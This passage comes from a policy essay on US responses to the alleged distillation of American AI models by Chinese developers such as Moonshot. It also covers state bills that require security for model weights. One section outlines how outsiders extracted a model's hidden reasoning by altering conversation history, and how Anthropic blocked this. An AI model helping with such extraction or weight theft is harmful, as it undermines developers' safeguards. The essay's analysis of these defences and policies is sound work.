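Anthropic did not sign. In a reply published on 27 July, Amodei asked for a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation operations" but said the company had never advocated a ban on open weights (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*).

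The letter is mostly about the benefits of open models and does not contain the word "China". Its passage on distillation surprised Willison, a programmer who writes about AI. The signatories called distillation a widely used technique and asked policymakers not to confuse legitimate methods with misappropriation. Thorbecke described this as a challenge to Washington's talk of theft. But the signatories also wrote that "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models raise legitimate concerns", and recommended "targeted legal and commercial frameworks" to deal with them.

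Horowitz joined the argument on 26 July in an interview on his firm's podcast. According to a16z's summary, he considers open source critical for security, innovation and competition, and discussed what would happen if a few laboratories dominated the industry. The firm had just signed a letter taking the same position.

### What Washington had decided by December

The administration did not ban Chinese models. By mid-October it had neither put any Chinese developer on the Entity List over distillation nor issued a comprehensive policy on the practice, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). The companies it added to the list in November were Megaspeed, a Singapore-based business that rents out computing power, and six affiliates. It suspected them of diverting chips to China, according to Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential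 loophole for lower-performance chips*.

Officials did restrict the government's own use of Chinese models. On 19 October the Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products and other companies' services that use its model. The department feared that sensitive data would reach China, according to The Korea Times' *China says US' DeepSeek ban disregards Xi-Trump consensus* (2026). Congress was considering wider limits. The China FIREWALL Act would bar federal agencies from buying Chinese models or software built on them. A clause in the Senate's defence bill would cover ten named Chinese developers, including Moonshot, and models distilled from theirs, so an American startup that had trained its model on Kimi K3's answers might lose the Pentagon as a customer.

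The measure that hurt Moonshot most was a Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November. It requires many overseas data centres to get a licence before they rent large amounts of advanced American computing power to Chinese companies. The threshold is roughly the power of 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Operators already renting out such power need permission by 17 February 2027 to continue, VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reported on 3 December.

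Moonshot rents much of its computing power abroad. A person familiar with the company told Reuters that losing that supply entirely could slow its major releases from one every six months to one a year or fewer. The administration had thus found a way to slow Moonshot without proving that it had copied anything, and without taking Kimi K3 away from its American users.

### Whether Moonshot distilled Claude

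Kratsios published no evidence for his claims, and several AI researchers criticised him for this, according to *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026). He may have had intelligence or company records that he could not release, but outsiders could not check his claims.

His accusation about chips combined two kinds of conduct, buying them and renting them. If Moonshot bought GB300 servers, it probably broke American export rules. Renting time on such chips in Thailand may not have broken those rules, because many lawmakers regarded rented computing power as a loophole in the controls, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). The November rule was meant to close that loophole. Neither buying nor renting the chips is evidence of distillation.

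Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, ridiculed the claim about Fable on X. He wrote that Fable became public on 1 July and Kimi K3 on 15 July, so his company must have trained a frontier model "in JUST 15 DAYS". He left out that Anthropic first launched Fable 5 on 9 June, about five weeks before Kimi K3.

Five weeks is still very little time to train a model of that size from scratch, but distillation does not require starting from scratch. Developers first pretrain a model, which takes most of the computing power and produces its basic abilities, and then refine it for particular tasks in post-training. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told VOA that defences against distillation mainly affect post-training. Moonshot could have pretrained Kimi K3 months earlier and refined it on Fable's answers in June. Kratsios also accused the company of distilling American models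 in general, and older ones had been available for much longer. Xian's reply therefore shows that Fable cannot have been the source of most of Kimi K3's abilities, but it does not rule out that Moonshot used Fable.

The company's formal denial has a similar gap. Moonshot told a Chinese newspaper that Kimi K3's gains came from original changes to its architecture, the design of the network. But a developer could make such changes and still distil a rival's model. When Moonshot launched Kimi K3, it also credited better training and data recipes, and distilled answers are one kind of training data.

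China's commerce ministry denied the accusation and said it lacked "any actual evidence". It also said many American companies had distilled Chinese models. CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, a translation from a research centre at Georgetown University, notes the tension between rejecting the charge and calling the practice widespread in both countries. The ministry argued that Chinese models appear too soon after American ones to be copies. But the interval would also be short if Chinese developers collected a new model's answers as soon as it came out.

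Better evidence arrived in the autumn. In September Anthropic said it had observed nearly 200 million exchanges linked to suspected distillation, and attributed them to Chinese developers including Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai. OpenAI said it had disrupted an effort to extract its models' hidden reasoning, and linked part of that effort to people associated with Moonshot. Both companies compete with Moonshot, and neither gave outsiders enough information to check the attribution. But in November a person familiar with Moonshot's operations told Reuters that safeguards against distillation had slowed the company's work. The source added that Moonshot had begun to distil models from Google and Meta instead, because Anthropic's and OpenAI's had become harder to use, The Business Times reported. The source is anonymous but has no obvious reason to support Anthropic's account.

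It is therefore likely that Moonshot has distilled American models, though whether it used Fable for Kimi K3 remains unproven.

### How much distillation could have contributed

Independent observers doubt that distillation explains most of Kimi K3's quality. In Interconnects, Lambert, who has trained open models, wrote that distillation contributed "at most to a relatively small degree". He thought Moonshot was solving many of the same problems as OpenAI and Anthropic. Anastasios Angelopoulos, who runs the model-ranking company Arena, told The Information that Kimi K3 challenged the idea that Chinese open models advance just by learning from American ones. The model had topped Arena's coding leaderboard, ahead of Fable 5.

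These are informed opinions rather than measurements. Lambert notes that a model trained by distillation can outperform the one it learned from, so Kimi K3's first place in coding does not rule out copying. Both men spoke before the autumn disclosures, and both their organisations signed the open letter.

The volume of copying gives a rough idea of its possible effect. If each exchange that Anthropic observed contained 2,000 tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write, the total would be 400 billion tokens. Developers commonly pretrain large models on tens of trillions, so even if one company had collected all the exchanges, they would make up about one or two per cent of its pretraining data. For post-training, 400 billion tokens would be an enormous collection. This fits Chan's view that distillation helps a developer polish a model more than build one.

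Z.ai planned to release its GLM-5.5 model in November but did not, and a source told Reuters that more effective safeguards against distillation were part of the reason. This suggests that distillation had been useful to the company. But Z.ai released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, on 23 November and said a new design made it perform like models three to four times its size, so Chinese developers can evidently still make progress on their own. Distillation probably saves them weeks or a few months on some models, but nobody has published a reliable figure.

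### Whether copying answers is theft

Even Kratsios distinguished legitimate distillation from covert theft of American technology. The dispute is about what makes a particular use of distillation theft.

Researchers who rejected the word "theft" pointed out that nobody holds a copyright in a model's answers. One writer argued in Semafor that distillation is no more theft than what AI companies did when they trained their models on his book. Weber and Renbarger thought Anthropic and OpenAI deserved the derision they received for claiming rights over their models' output after building those models on other people's work. This is a fair objection to any claim that learning from someone else's text is theft in itself. A company that defends its own training on books and websites cannot easily make that claim.

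But the American companies also complain about how their rivals obtained the answers. The companies' terms of service forbid customers to use the answers to train competing models. Doing so breaks a contract, which is not usually called theft. A customer who opens accounts under false names to get round a block also deceives the company. Extracting a model's hidden reasoning comes closest to stealing a trade secret, because the developer sells the answer but hides the reasoning behind it. Training on a lawfully bought book involves none of these wrongs, though AI companies that used pirated copies are in a weaker position to object.

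Anthropic's request for a law against such distillation suggests some doubt about whether it is already illegal. "Unauthorised distillation" is a safer term than "theft" until a court or Congress settles the matter.

If distillation saves China two months, the American lead shrinks by two months, whether or not a court would call it theft. An accelerationist who says that copying answers is not theft may be right, but still has to say whether losing two months this way matters as much as losing them to regulation.

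Distillation is also a test of whether protection works and whether companies will provide it unprompted. In October Anthropic said its new defences had reduced the amount of reasoning outsiders could extract by 90 to 99%. According to Zhou, Anthropic stopped users from altering a conversation's history, which they had done to draw out the reasoning, and kept older models from reading the reasoning of newer ones. It also banned tens of thousands of accounts. Anthropic acknowledged that it lost revenue and might disrupt honest customers.

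David Sacks suggested that defences like these reduced the need for the government to step in. Such defences do show that a company will protect itself when its sales are at stake. But Anthropic warned that copying would move to less protected services unless other companies adopted similar defences, and Moonshot's reported switch to Google and Meta matches that prediction. Companies acting alone can therefore protect their own models without doing much to protect the country's lead.

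### Three measures that people confused

Participants in the dispute often argued as if the government had to either punish China or leave everyone alone. It had at least three decisions to make:

| Measure | Purpose | Position by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Punish Moonshot | Make illegal copying or chip smuggling costly for the company responsible | No Entity List designation over distillation by mid-October, but a new rule threatens its supply of rented chips |
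| Stop distillation | Keep rivals from training on American models' answers without permission | Developers run their own defences, and there was no comprehensive federal policy by mid-October |
| Ban downloads | Keep Americans from using Chinese weights | No general ban, but civilian agencies may not use DeepSeek |

Someone who takes theft seriously can consistently support the first two measures and oppose the third, because they can reasonably prefer a penalty that falls on the thief. A ban on downloads would not recover anything Moonshot had copied or prevent it from copying more. The weights would stay available outside the United States, and American startups would bear most of the burden.

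The best opposing argument is that Americans reward copying when they adopt the resulting model. For this reason, countries sometimes refuse to import goods made with stolen secrets. This argument applies more strongly to paying Moonshot for its service than to running a free copy of its model, which earns the company publicity but no fee. The government could ban payments to Moonshot while still allowing people to download the model.

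The measures can be hard to separate in practice. According to the Axios report that Interconnects quoted, putting Chinese laboratories on the Entity List would effectively have cut off American access without a licence. A startup that opposed listing Moonshot might therefore have been protecting its access rather than excusing the company. China's commerce ministry also conflated the measures when it cited the startups' letter as American opposition to sanctions, although the startups had asked only to keep their access to the models.

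### Whether the startups' allies used the China threat selectively

a16z uses China as a reason to reject regulation, and in July it signed a defence of open models at the moment when officials wanted to act against a Chinese one. This looks selective, but signing was compatible with its earlier position. The firm has long argued that limits on open models would hurt American companies, and a ban on downloads would be such a limit. It also signed a text that accepted legal action against unlawful extraction. Microsoft organised the letter, so the absence of China from it is not good evidence of what a16z wanted to avoid.

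The firm's warnings about Chinese models add to the tension in its position. In April a16z warned that Chinese weights would spread Chinese values, and Ramaswamy and Perault warned that the United States would lose influence over the infrastructure of AI. If they are right, every American startup that builds on Kimi K3 adds to the problem. a16z can answer that Americans should use Chinese models until better American ones exist, as the Little Tech Association implied. That answer is consistent, but it means tolerating dependence on China for now, and the firm is less willing to tolerate a few days' delay from a safety rule.

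Y Combinator is harder to accuse of selectivity. It opposed SB 1047 and joined the association that opposed cutting off Chinese models, and both positions follow from wanting cheap, lightly regulated AI for startups. A critic would also need to show that Y Combinator has said regulation should be rejected because of China.

Some people at closed laboratories also used the Chinese threat when it suited their interests. Weber and Renbarger reported that Ball, who worked at OpenAI, wrote that he expected the government to create "large amounts of regulatory risk" for companies that used Chinese models, by having every agency issue informal guidance that spread fear and doubt. They suspected that he also wanted this to happen. Such guidance would have driven customers towards OpenAI and left American businesses with the kind of legal uncertainty that accelerationists usually condemn. Sacks called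 the idea "completely unacceptable", which was consistent with his opposition to regulation, even though it targeted Chinese models.

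## Security duties in the laws they opposed

Anthropic and OpenAI had no legal duty to defend against distillation, but they did so because copying threatened their sales. Premise 5 is that developers will not guard their models well enough unless the law requires it. A company has less commercial reason to stop a foreign state from quietly copying its model's weights than to stop a rival from taking its customers. Legislators in California and New York have written bills with security requirements for AI developers, and accelerationists have campaigned against some of those bills and legislators.

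### Whether companies protect their weights enough unaided

A company whose model weights are stolen can keep selling access to the model, so its loss may be much smaller than the value of the weights. The loss is large if criminals publish the model or a competitor sells it cheaply, because customers leave. But the company may lose hardly any sales if a Chinese intelligence agency copies the model to study it or to break into foreign networks, partly because Beijing already blocks American AI services. The company's accounts do not include the harm to hacking victims or to the American lead in AI.

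*Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* cited the high value of the weights as a reason to trust companies. That value should lead companies to keep out criminals and commercial rivals, but it is a weaker reason to expect them to spend heavily against spies. A security measure that costs $50 million a year and lowers the yearly chance of theft by ten percentage points pays for itself only if a theft would cost the company more than $500 million. A leading developer could lose that much if its best model leaked to everyone, but perhaps not if a spy agency kept its copy secret.

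Anthropic's conduct fits this pattern, since it voluntarily adopted protection against non-state attackers but makes stronger protection depend on what its competitors do. The think tank IAPS (2025) told the White House that model theft was a key threat and that government could fill gaps in model security research that private companies overlook. One company's policy and a think tank's opinion support premise 5 somewhat, but they don't show how much security the industry would buy without a law.

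Even if companies buy too little security, a legal duty may not be the best remedy. Attackers change their methods faster than legislators amend laws, so a fixed list of controls goes out of date, while a vague duty to take "reasonable" care leaves a company guessing what a court would accept. A duty to report thefts can give companies a reason to look less hard for intruders. The strongest defences also need help that only a government can provide, such as warnings from intelligence agencies and thorough background checks. A company might accept this help more readily from a partner than from a regulator that could fine it.

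But a company can leave a voluntary arrangement, or refuse to join because its rivals haven't. A law binds all companies at once, which is what Anthropic says it is waiting for. Help and compulsion can also be combined, as Khosla proposed in 2024. Premise 5 is therefore plausible for attacks by strong states, though it rests more on reasoning about incentives than on measurement. It is doubtful for ordinary crime, because companies already have good reason to defend themselves against it.

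### What the three bills required

The strictest of the bills was SB 1047, which California state senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that year. AGORA, an archive of AI laws and bills, includes a late version, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024). The bill would have required developers to put "reasonable administrative, technical, and physical cybersecurity protections" in place before starting to train a very large model. These protections had to suit the risks, including the risk from "advanced persistent threats". The bill defined such a threat as an adversary with great expertise and resources that can combine hacking, physical intrusion and deception to steal information, a definition that a Chinese intelligence service would fit.

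SB 1047 would also have required a yearly outside audit from 2026. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the state could have sought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30% for later violations. The bill would also have made data centres identify any customer that used enough computing power to train a model covered by the bill, which might have helped expose Chinese developers renting American chips.

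California's SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, is much lighter. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the largest developers must publish and follow a framework that covers, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights against "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". Each company decides how much security to promise in its framework.

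New York's RAISE Act began closer to SB 1047 and ended closer to SB 53. AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025) records that the first version required a written security protocol with reasonable protections against "sophisticated actors". *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety* (Ha, 2025) reports that Hochul proposed scaling the bill back after the technology industry lobbied against it. She signed the original in December 2025, and legislators agreed to make her changes the next year. The replacement, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, swapped the security duty for SB 53's clause on published practices and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. The lower fine is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company subject to the security duty. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027,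 according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

| Bill | What a developer must do to secure weights | When it must report their theft | Who has the security duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Put reasonable protections in place before training begins | Within 72 hours, if the theft demonstrably raises the risk of a catastrophe | Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations at a cost above $100 million, or spends over $10 million on a large adaptation of one |
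| SB 53 | Publish its own practices and follow them | Within 15 days, if the theft results in death or injury | Developers that have used more than 10²⁶ operations on a model and have yearly revenue above $500 million |
| RAISE, first version | Write and carry out a protocol with reasonable protections before deployment | Within 72 hours, if there is evidence that the theft raises the risk of a catastrophe | Developers that have spent over $100 million on computing power to train frontier models |
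| RAISE, final version | Publish its own practices in detail and follow them | Within 72 hours, if the theft results in death or injury | The same developers as under SB 53 |

The revenue threshold in SB 53 and the final RAISE Act exempts nearly all startups from the security duty. An exempt company still has to report serious incidents if it trains a model above the computing threshold. SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act had no revenue test, so they could have covered a startup that had never sold anything if it had spent more than $100 million on computing power. Few startups can spend that much, but those that can include some of the ones investors value most.

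The reporting requirements differ most for the kind of theft that matters to the American lead. Suppose Chinese spies copy an unreleased model that is good at hacking and keep it secret. Under SB 1047 or the first RAISE Act, the developer would probably have had to tell state officials within 72 hours of finding out, because the theft makes a catastrophic cyberattack more likely. Under the two enacted laws, it would have to report the theft only if it led to death or injury. Officials might therefore not know about a theft that had already erased months of the lead.

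The timing of the duty also matters, because a thief gains most from a model that its developer has not yet released. SB 1047 would have protected such a model from the start of training, whereas the first RAISE Act required a protocol only before deployment. SB 53 is better on this point than its lighter burden suggests, because it specifically covers unreleased weights.

None of these texts requires a developer to guard its algorithmic secrets. Linwei Ding took documents about chips and data centres, which a clause on model weights would not have covered. The bills are also about public safety, so they define the harm as mass casualties or enormous damage rather than a lost lead over China. An accelerationist who wanted above all to stop Chinese espionage could reasonably find the bills, especially their final versions, badly designed for that. Some supporters of regulation were also disappointed.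 Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) contrasted SB 53 with the original RAISE Act, which required companies to have reasonable cybersecurity protections.

### The objections to SB 1047

a16z cited China against SB 1047 from early in its campaign. It set up a website, stopsb1047.com, which claimed that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI development" and supplied a form letter for voters to send to their representatives, according to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*.

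Anjney Midha, then a partner at the firm, made the argument at more length in *What You Need to Know About SB 1047* (2024). He said that adversarial countries were not slowing their own innovation and that the bill proposed "almost an asymmetric warfare against ourselves". He called for "AI security over safety", by which he meant defending the country against people who use AI for phishing, deepfakes and disinformation. He did not discuss model theft. He also wanted "zero liability at the model layer"; his point was that the law should target people who misuse models. Taken literally, that would rule out penalties for a developer that left its weights unguarded, though he was describing how he would regulate AI in general.

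Y Combinator objected that software developers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse", Transformer reported. This objection is about liability and has nothing to do with guarding model weights. Y Combinator organised a letter that listed more than 140 companies as signatories, according to ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation*.

In a letter of 1 July, Wiener (2024) told both organisations that the claims that his bill would effectively ban open release and the claim about prison were false. He added that he was still waiting for either of them to send detailed proposals for improving the bill. This was an opportunity for them to say which parts they could accept.

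a16z (2024) replied on 2 August in a letter from its chief legal officer, Jaikumar Ramaswamy. He wrote that Chinese companies were rapidly catching up with the most advanced American models, which made this "the worst time" for new burdens, and that the bill might drive developers to other states or countries, China included. Most of the letter concerns other matters. Ramaswamy objected that the bill would burden startups, threaten executives with prosecution for perjury, create new liability, hurt California's economy, use vague terms, require a "kill switch" and disadvantage open models. He also argued that it violated the US Constitution by interfering with commerce between states.

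Ramaswamy mentioned the security duty once, listing cybersecurity protections with safety protocols, yearly reviews and audits among obligations that are "expensive and burdensome to comply with", especially for new startups. So a16z objected to the duty only as one of several compliance burdens. It did not argue that theft was unlikely or that protection would fail, nor did it offer to keep the clause if Wiener dropped the others.

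Two of Ramaswamy's other objections were about security. He warned that hackers could exploit a kill switch, much as they exploit a back door in encryption. He also feared that "competitors or bad actors" could obtain a developer's secrets by requesting its safety reports under California's public records law. Both worries are reasonable, and the second shows that a16z took the loss of secrets seriously when regulation would cause it. If the firm thinks a leaked safety report would do real damage, it should expect a stolen model to do more.

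Ramaswamy also called the bill's benefits to California "essentially nil", without counting making theft harder as a benefit. This is the closest the letter comes to discounting the risk. But he was making a legal argument that weighs a state law's burdens on national commerce against its local benefits. Stopping Chinese espionage would mostly benefit the country as a whole, so he could leave it out of that comparison without thinking it worthless.

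Ramaswamy's strongest point concerned startups, and he overstated it. He wrote that even young AI companies routinely exceeded the $100 million threshold, and that several in a16z's portfolio had raised more than that to pay for training. But the threshold applied to the cost of training a single model, not to the money a company had raised. The model also had to exceed 10²⁶ operations, and a16z itself counted "at least three" models above an even lower mark, 3 × 10²⁵, with examples from Google, Meta and OpenAI. Ramaswamy was right that the number of such models would grow quickly.

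Legislators amended the draft that Ramaswamy attacked. The version AGORA reproduces keeps the security duty, but it exempts safety protocols and audit reports from the public records law and lets developers remove trade secrets from the published copies. It applies the shutdown requirement only to models the developer controls, and it excludes cheap adaptations of large models. These amendments addressed some of a16z's objections, but not its view that the state should leave model development alone.

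### The campaign against Alex Bores

Alex Bores sponsored the RAISE Act in the New York Assembly, and Leading the Future spent $8 million against him when he ran for Congress. The committee says it wants a single national framework that would help America win the race against China. That is a reason to oppose any state law on AI development, whatever the law contains, so it does not show what the committee thinks about securing model weights. The committee also planned to advertise on other subjects, so the campaign shows even less about its views on espionage.

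Micah Lasher, who beat Bores in the primary, also sponsored the RAISE Act and is listed second, after Bores, in the text that AGORA reproduces. Leading the Future spent $8 million to defeat one supporter of the bill in a race that another supporter won. The spending may still have influenced legislators elsewhere, who could see what happened to the man most closely associated with the law. But the result was not a defeat for the RAISE Act, and still less for its security clause.

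The industry's lobbying in Albany had a clearer effect on security. The version that followed has a weaker duty to protect weights and a much narrower duty to report their theft. Ha does not say which clauses the lobbyists wanted to change, and Hochul may simply have preferred to match California's law, so it would be wrong to conclude that the lobbyists set out to weaken protection against spies.

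### Whether a security duty fits a16z's principle

a16z's main principle is that government should regulate harmful uses of AI and leave development alone. Matt Perault of its policy staff gave the reason in Marketplace's *The case for a comprehensive federal law to oversee AI* (2025), an interview after DeepSeek's R1 had appeared. He said that rules on model development "literally slow the process of developing models" and so put American companies at a disadvantage against Chinese ones.

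A duty to secure weights does not fit neatly on either side of this line. It does not limit a model's size, training data or capabilities, just as a rule on storing explosives does not dictate their recipe. But strict security changes who may work on a model, where they work and how fast they can move data, and it applies before anyone has been harmed. An investor could fairly call that a rule on development, particularly at the levels where RAND expects security to reduce productivity.

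The principle has a more basic problem with foreign espionage because it relies on punishing the person who does the harm, and American courts can rarely punish a Chinese intelligence officer who stays in China. Stealing trade secrets is already a crime, but the threat of prison does little to deter someone the police cannot arrest. In other areas, a16z can argue that enforcing existing law is enough, but security against a foreign state depends mainly on preventing theft, and only the developer can secure its own systems.

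The firm does not apply the principle absolutely. In *Setting the Agenda for Global AI Leadership*, a16z proposed that the federal government take responsibility for laws on the "design, construction, and performance of AI models". According to The Daily Upside's *Silicon Valley's Most Prestigious VC Pitches AI Regulatory Ideas to Congress*, a16z released a roadmap for Congress the week after President Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws. In the roadmap, the firm again wanted Congress to lead on regulating development, and it accepted that developers should have to publish basic facts about their models. A federal security duty would therefore fit the firm's view of who should regulate, and perhaps its view of what they may regulate.

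a16z proposed neither such a duty nor a voluntary alternative to it in the roadmap or in its published summary of its advice on the 2025 AI Action Plan. It could have asked for intelligence briefings for laboratories, help with vetting, or public research on protecting weights, none of which would burden a startup. Supporting open models did not prevent others from doing so. IFP, the Institute for Progress, recommended in its own response to the Action Plan inquiry that the government support American open-source AI and also "accelerate and secure" the construction of data centres.

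This is a more serious gap than the firm's opposition to SB 1047. a16z had many reasons to dislike that bill apart from its security duty, so opposing the bill doesn't show that it opposed the duty. Most of those reasons would not apply to a federal law that required only companies with revenue above $500 million to protect their weights, since it would exempt nearly all startups and would not conflict with any principle about what states should regulate. If a16z opposed that law as well, it would have to explain whether it thinks the largest laboratories already protect themselves well enough, or that the added protection would slow America down more than preventing theft would help it.
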